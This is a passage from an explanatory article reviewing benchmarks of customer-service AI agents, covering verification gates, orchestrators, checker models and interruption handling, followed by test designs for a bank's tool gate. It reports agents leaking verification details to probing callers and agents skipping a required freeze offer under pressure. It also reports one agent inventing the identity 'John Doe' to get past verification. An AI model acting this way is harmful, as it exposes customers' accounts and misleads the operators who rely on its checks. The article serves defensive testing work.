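| Caller applied pressure as a bank employee | 32 |
| Caller spoke a prompt injection aloud | 32 |
| Caller claimed to have passed verification earlier | 29 |
| Caller asked which detail was wrong | 13 |
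| Caller failed verification repeatedly | 11 |
| Caller tried to find out a name or address | 11 |
| Impatient caller tried to skip the offer to freeze the card | 13 |
| Caller demanded a replacement card without a freeze | 1 |

The agents were good at refusing to act for an unverified caller but much worse at withholding information, and they often revealed details that would help the caller pass verification on the next attempt. A verification tool that returns only "match" or "no match" would prevent most of these disclosures.

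The last two rows concern the bank's rule that the agent must offer a freeze before it replaces a lost or stolen card. When callers pushed, the agents usually skipped the offer. A gate could block calls to the replacement tool until the runtime had recorded the offer.

Each result comes from a single script, so another script for the same trick might have worked better or worse. A language model graded the calls, and the researchers had no human verdicts to check its grades against.

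### Account access blocked by code

The same group's second benchmark, VAmoS Energy, moves the access rule into the tools. At its imaginary electricity company, a verification tool compares the caller's answers with the record. No account tool can run until the verification tool reports a match, but the agent can still transfer the caller to a human.

Meyer and colleagues ran 4,200 calls with 14 voice systems in September 2026. They excluded 402 calls that faults in the test had spoiled, such as a simulated caller that departed from the script. Of the remaining 3,798 calls, 3,635 received a verdict, and they counted the other 163 as failures.

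The systems followed the access rule on 99.0% of the judged calls but made exactly the required account changes on 54.8%. Only 29.1% of all counted calls passed every check, including checks on the amounts the agent quoted and the confirmations it had to get. The best system passed every check on 44.7% of calls.

A call passes the access check if the agent uses no account tool and reveals nothing private before verification. The agent can easily meet both conditions when an honest caller never gets through verification, so the 99.0% can include calls that wasted the caller's time. On 44.4% of the judged calls, the agent followed the access rule but failed to make the right account changes.

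The other 1%, about 36 calls, may not include any real breach either. An agent would fail the check if it requested an account tool too early, even though the tool would not run, or if it stated account details it had made up. Some failures may also be mistakes by the language model that judged the calls, since the logs sometimes put events in the wrong order. Meyer and colleagues don't break the 1% down.

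The test doesn't measure how well the agent resists fraud. The callers make some requests the agent should refuse, such as a 16-day extension when the limit is 15, but none of the listed requests is an attempt to get into someone else's account.

Most of the failures had little to do with permissions. Agents failed to carry out an action the caller had confirmed if she then moved on to another request, or they quoted the wrong limit. They completed 38.7% of calls with no background noise but 8.6% with a television on, because they often mistook the broadcast for the caller's voice. In three tasks that no system solved, the caller had missed an instalment of a payment plan. The account tool reported only overdue bills, so it returned zero, and the agents repeated that figure without checking the tool for payment plans.

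The simulated caller often didn't notice failures. It declared its goal met on 2,072 calls, 54.2% of which had failed. It could hear the agent say "your payment is recorded" but couldn't see whether any tool had recorded the right amount. A company that judged its agent by customer satisfaction would miss these errors until customers complained.

The study contains two clues about honest callers who got stuck. First, agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones to a human, although none of the tasks needed a transfer. Second, the verification tool matches names by sound, which accepts many misspellings but can reject "Kamila" when the record says "Camila", because the first letter must be the same. Of the 4,200 calls, roughly 1,140 passed, and 336 of those got through verification only because of this lenient matching. Exact matching would have rejected those callers, at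 least until the agent asked them to spell their names.

The difference between the 99.0% and the 33% to 39% that agents scored in the first study doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the two studies used different companies, callers and agents. Agents in the first study had five tools and mostly handled one request per call, while those in the second had 16 tools, two to four requests per call, and background noise on most calls. The low scores also come from calls in which callers probed for private details, while the 99.0% comes from calls by ordinary customers. Meyer and colleagues say that the two benchmarks don't form a controlled comparison.

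Everyone who wrote the two studies works for Veris AI, which built the simulation platform that the tests ran on. The company has an interest in finding that voice agents need this kind of testing. But the researchers published the agents' code, and they excluded spoiled calls whether the agent had passed or failed.

### Moving the state out of the prompt

A fair test of an external state record would run the same model on the same task twice and change only where the state is kept. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with JourneyBench, a benchmark of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and phone services.

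Each agent had two versions. In the first, one long prompt contained the whole procedure, with its branches written as if-then statements, and the model could see every tool. In the second, a program called an orchestrator tracked the current step, and the model saw only that step's instructions and tools. After each tool call, the orchestrator read the result, picked the next step by fixed rules, and replaced the instructions and tool list.

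A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one, or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of arguments the agent filled in correctly. With GPT-4o, the average score rose from 0.564 with the long prompt to 0.717 with the orchestrator. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.437 to 0.649, which is higher than GPT-4o's average with the long prompt.

The gain depended on whether anything went wrong during the conversation.

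| Situation | GPT-4o, long prompt | GPT-4o, orchestrator | GPT-4o-mini, long prompt | GPT-4o-mini, orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| The customer lacks a needed detail | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |

When everything worked, both models did equally well with either version. When a tool failed or a detail was missing, the agent with the long prompt often went on to the next step anyway, such as making a loan decision without the credit check. With the orchestrator, the agent stopped because it lacked the result needed to move on. Testing the two designs only on smooth conversations would therefore not show the orchestrator's benefit.

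One of GPT-4o's figures is probably a misprint. Its average score with the orchestrator is given as 0.717, but the three scores in the table average 0.753. The reported averages for every other model and version match their scores. The orchestrator helps GPT-4o with either average.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of where the state was kept, because the orchestrator also changed the prompt length and the list of tools. An agent that can't see the loan decision tool can't call it too early, regardless of what tracks the current step. The tools also returned prewritten answers, and the models are old. Employees of Observe.AI wrote the paper, and the company says it uses the orchestrated design for more than 6,000 customer calls a day. That shows the design is practical, but it also gives them a reason to favour it.

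The scores reward an agent for stopping when it should. They don't show whether it then offered the customer a way forward.

### A second model as the checker

A company can have a second model check each action before the runtime carries it out, instead of writing rules in code. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs.

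One model had three roles: planning the next step, proposing an action, and checking the proposal against the company's rules. If the checker rejected the proposal, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in one turn, the runtime accepted the last proposal anyway so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 runs, but a gate that protected real accounts would have to refuse at that point.

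The researchers counted a completed task as safe only if the agent broke no rule along the way.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed, with checker | Safely completed, no checker | Safely completed, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
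| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The checker had little effect on task success. The largest fall was 3.4 percentage points, within the margin of error, and the other three rates rose slightly. The main overhead was computing. With the planner and the checker, the agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text per conversation, but the share of tasks completed safely hardly changed.

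Sah and colleagues describe a gap between noticing a violation and recovering from it. They report that the checker caught 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals in the retail tasks, but that agents seldom went on to finish the task. The recovery figures look worse than they are, because these models seldom finished any task. They completed 21.3% of runs in which nothing went wrong, 18.7% of those in which the only problem was a rejection by the checker, and 7.7% of those with both a rejection and an invalid tool call.

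The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own audit. The audit flagged 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs for at least one identifier that the model had invented or that hadn't come from retrieved data. The checkers averaged only slightly more than one rejection per run, so they can't have caught most of what the audit counted. The audit may also be too strict, since its definition could cover an order number that the customer typed.

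In some runs, the agent did make up information, and the error was serious. In one retail task, the user hesitated to share personal details and asked for another way to verify. The agent called the lookup tool with the name John Doe and the postcode 12345. According to the researchers, the tool accepted them, and the run counted as a success.

Sah and colleagues suggest that code should reject any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. The bank's design is stricter about accounts, because its tools take the account from the state record and never from the model. Neither measure would stop a model from making up answers to the identity check. The runtime would have to confirm that the customer had supplied the answers, or collect them in a separate box.

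The approach did sometimes work. In one airline task, the agent tried to change a booking before verifying the customer. The checker blocked the change and identified the missing step, and the agent apologised, asked for the customer's details, and completed the task. Stronger models might recover this way much more often. With larger models and rules in code, Agent-C slightly raised the share of tasks completed.

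### Finding the right step after an interruption

Customers interrupt, especially on the phone, and an agent that loses its place may skip or repeat a step. In *IHBench*, Tang, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested how 27 configurations of speech models handle interruptions. They wrote 45 artificial conversations in which an agent works through fixed stages, and had the user interrupt at 428 points, usually in the middle of a sentence. The model being tested had to produce the next reply, which another model judged against two to four requirements, such as accepting a correction and returning to the right stage.

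The best configuration met all the requirements for 70.4% of the interruptions, and the worst for 39.5%. Most models coped well when the user added a relevant detail or briefly changed the subject, but did badly when the user only said "mm-hm". The agent should then continue its sentence from where it stopped, but OpenAI's models did so only 7% to 31% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did so 62% to 68% of the time, and the newer Gemini 3 models only 13% to 32%. In one example, the agent started over and jumped to a different stage.

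For the bank, mistaking an "mm-hm" for a yes could do more damage than a clumsy reply. A customer who says it while the agent is still reading the new number back is only showing that she is listening. A runtime that treated it as a yes would record a confirmation of digits she hadn't heard yet. The runtime should accept a confirmation only after the agent has read out the whole number. On the phone, it therefore has to track how much of the audio has played, not just what text the model has produced.

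Long conversations also made it harder for models to move the task forward. Of the 26 configurations that Tang and colleagues compared with a baseline model, 24 did worse as the conversation went on, and open models declined about three times as fast as commercial ones. Two of OpenAI's newest speech models didn't decline at all.

The models had to infer the current stage from the prompt and the conversation. A runtime with a state record could give the model the stage on every turn, which ought to help it keep its place, but the researchers didn't test that. A record of stages also wouldn't show how much of a sentence the customer had heard. The conversations were artificial and in English, although the judging model agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

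### Testing every combination

A company that wants to test its own design can begin without a model, because the gate is ordinary code. Suppose the bank's agent has four stages, three verification levels and 16 tools. That gives 4 × 3 × 16 = 192 combinations, and the bank can write down the right answer for each one. For `change_phone`, the 12 answers are:

| Stage | Not verified | Weak | Strong |
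|---|---|---|---|
| No number given | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Number read back | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Number confirmed | refuse | refuse | allow |
| Number changed | refuse | refuse | refuse |

A test program writes each stage and level into a test copy of the state record, sends the tool call directly to the gate, and compares the result with the table. All 192 cases should run in seconds, so the bank can repeat them after every software change.

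The bank should test even combinations that should never occur, such as a confirmed number from an unverified customer, because a bug elsewhere could produce one. It should report the "allow" and "refuse" cases separately, because a broken gate that refused everything would handle 11 of the 12 cases above correctly. Someone other than the gate's programmer should fill in the table, since a programmer who misunderstood the policy would make the same mistake in both the table and the gate.

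The grid leaves out the details of each call. The `allow` function has five conditions, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of true and false, and only one permits the change. Testing all 32 is easy, but six cases find most mistakes: one in which every condition holds, and five in which exactly one fails. If the programmer forgot to compare the confirmed number with the requested one, the case in which they differ would reveal the mistake, because the function would permit the change. By Meta's account, one code path in its reset tool did not compare email addresses, so the tool would have failed a test like this on that path. Li and colleagues generated many of their benchmark tasks similarly, by varying which conditions held.

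### Testing sequences

In all these cases, the test program wrote the state record itself, so these tests can't reveal a fault in the code that updates the record. To find such a fault, the bank also has to start from an empty record and send a series of events.

| Sequence | Correct result | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Verify, confirm a number, change it, request the same change again | Second change refused | The runtime doesn't count the first change |
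| Confirm one number, correct a digit and confirm again, request the first number | Refused | The old confirmation survives |
| Pass the check for account 3318, claim 3319, ask for a card on 3319 | Refused until a new check | A claim replaces the verified account |
| Use up all verification attempts, open a new chat, try again | Refused | The runtime counts failures per chat |
| Request a change in two chats at the same moment | One change | Both gates read the same old count |
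| Request a change, lose the connection, retry | One change | The retry counts as a new action |

Flaws that appear only in a sequence of steps are common in agents generally. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) confirmed 365 security flaws in 20 open-source agent applications, 302 of which required more than one tool.

Nobody can test every sequence of tool calls, since 16 tools allow just over a million (16⁵) sequences of five calls, before counting different arguments or anything the customer says. If the gate decides only from the state record and the request, it must give the same answer for the same record and request, however the record was reached. The test program can then try every event from every possible record instead of every history. With 12 combinations of stage and level and, say, six events, that makes 72 transitions. Counters and grants add more, though usually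 a manageable number. This method fails if the gate also reads something outside the record, such as a fraud alert in another system, unless the test varies that too.

The bank then needs to test the whole agent with a live model, because the conversation can go badly even when the gate works perfectly. It should run each scenario many times. In VAmoS Energy, the typical voice system had mixed results on 45 of the 100 tasks, passing at least one of its three attempts and failing at least one, although the background noise also varied.

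A long run of successes doesn't rule out rare failures. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible. That rate is about 9% after 33 successes out of 33, and it takes about 300 runs without a failure to lower it to 1%. A bank that allowed an agent to change phone numbers after 33 good conversations would be taking a considerable risk. This is a good reason to put the strict rules in code, where a few hundred exact tests can cover them.

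The live tests should include many honest customers with problems such as a stolen phone, a name that the speech software mishears, or a wrong digit noticed just after the change. For each customer, the bank should record whether they had completed the task, reached a human, or done neither by the end of the conversation.
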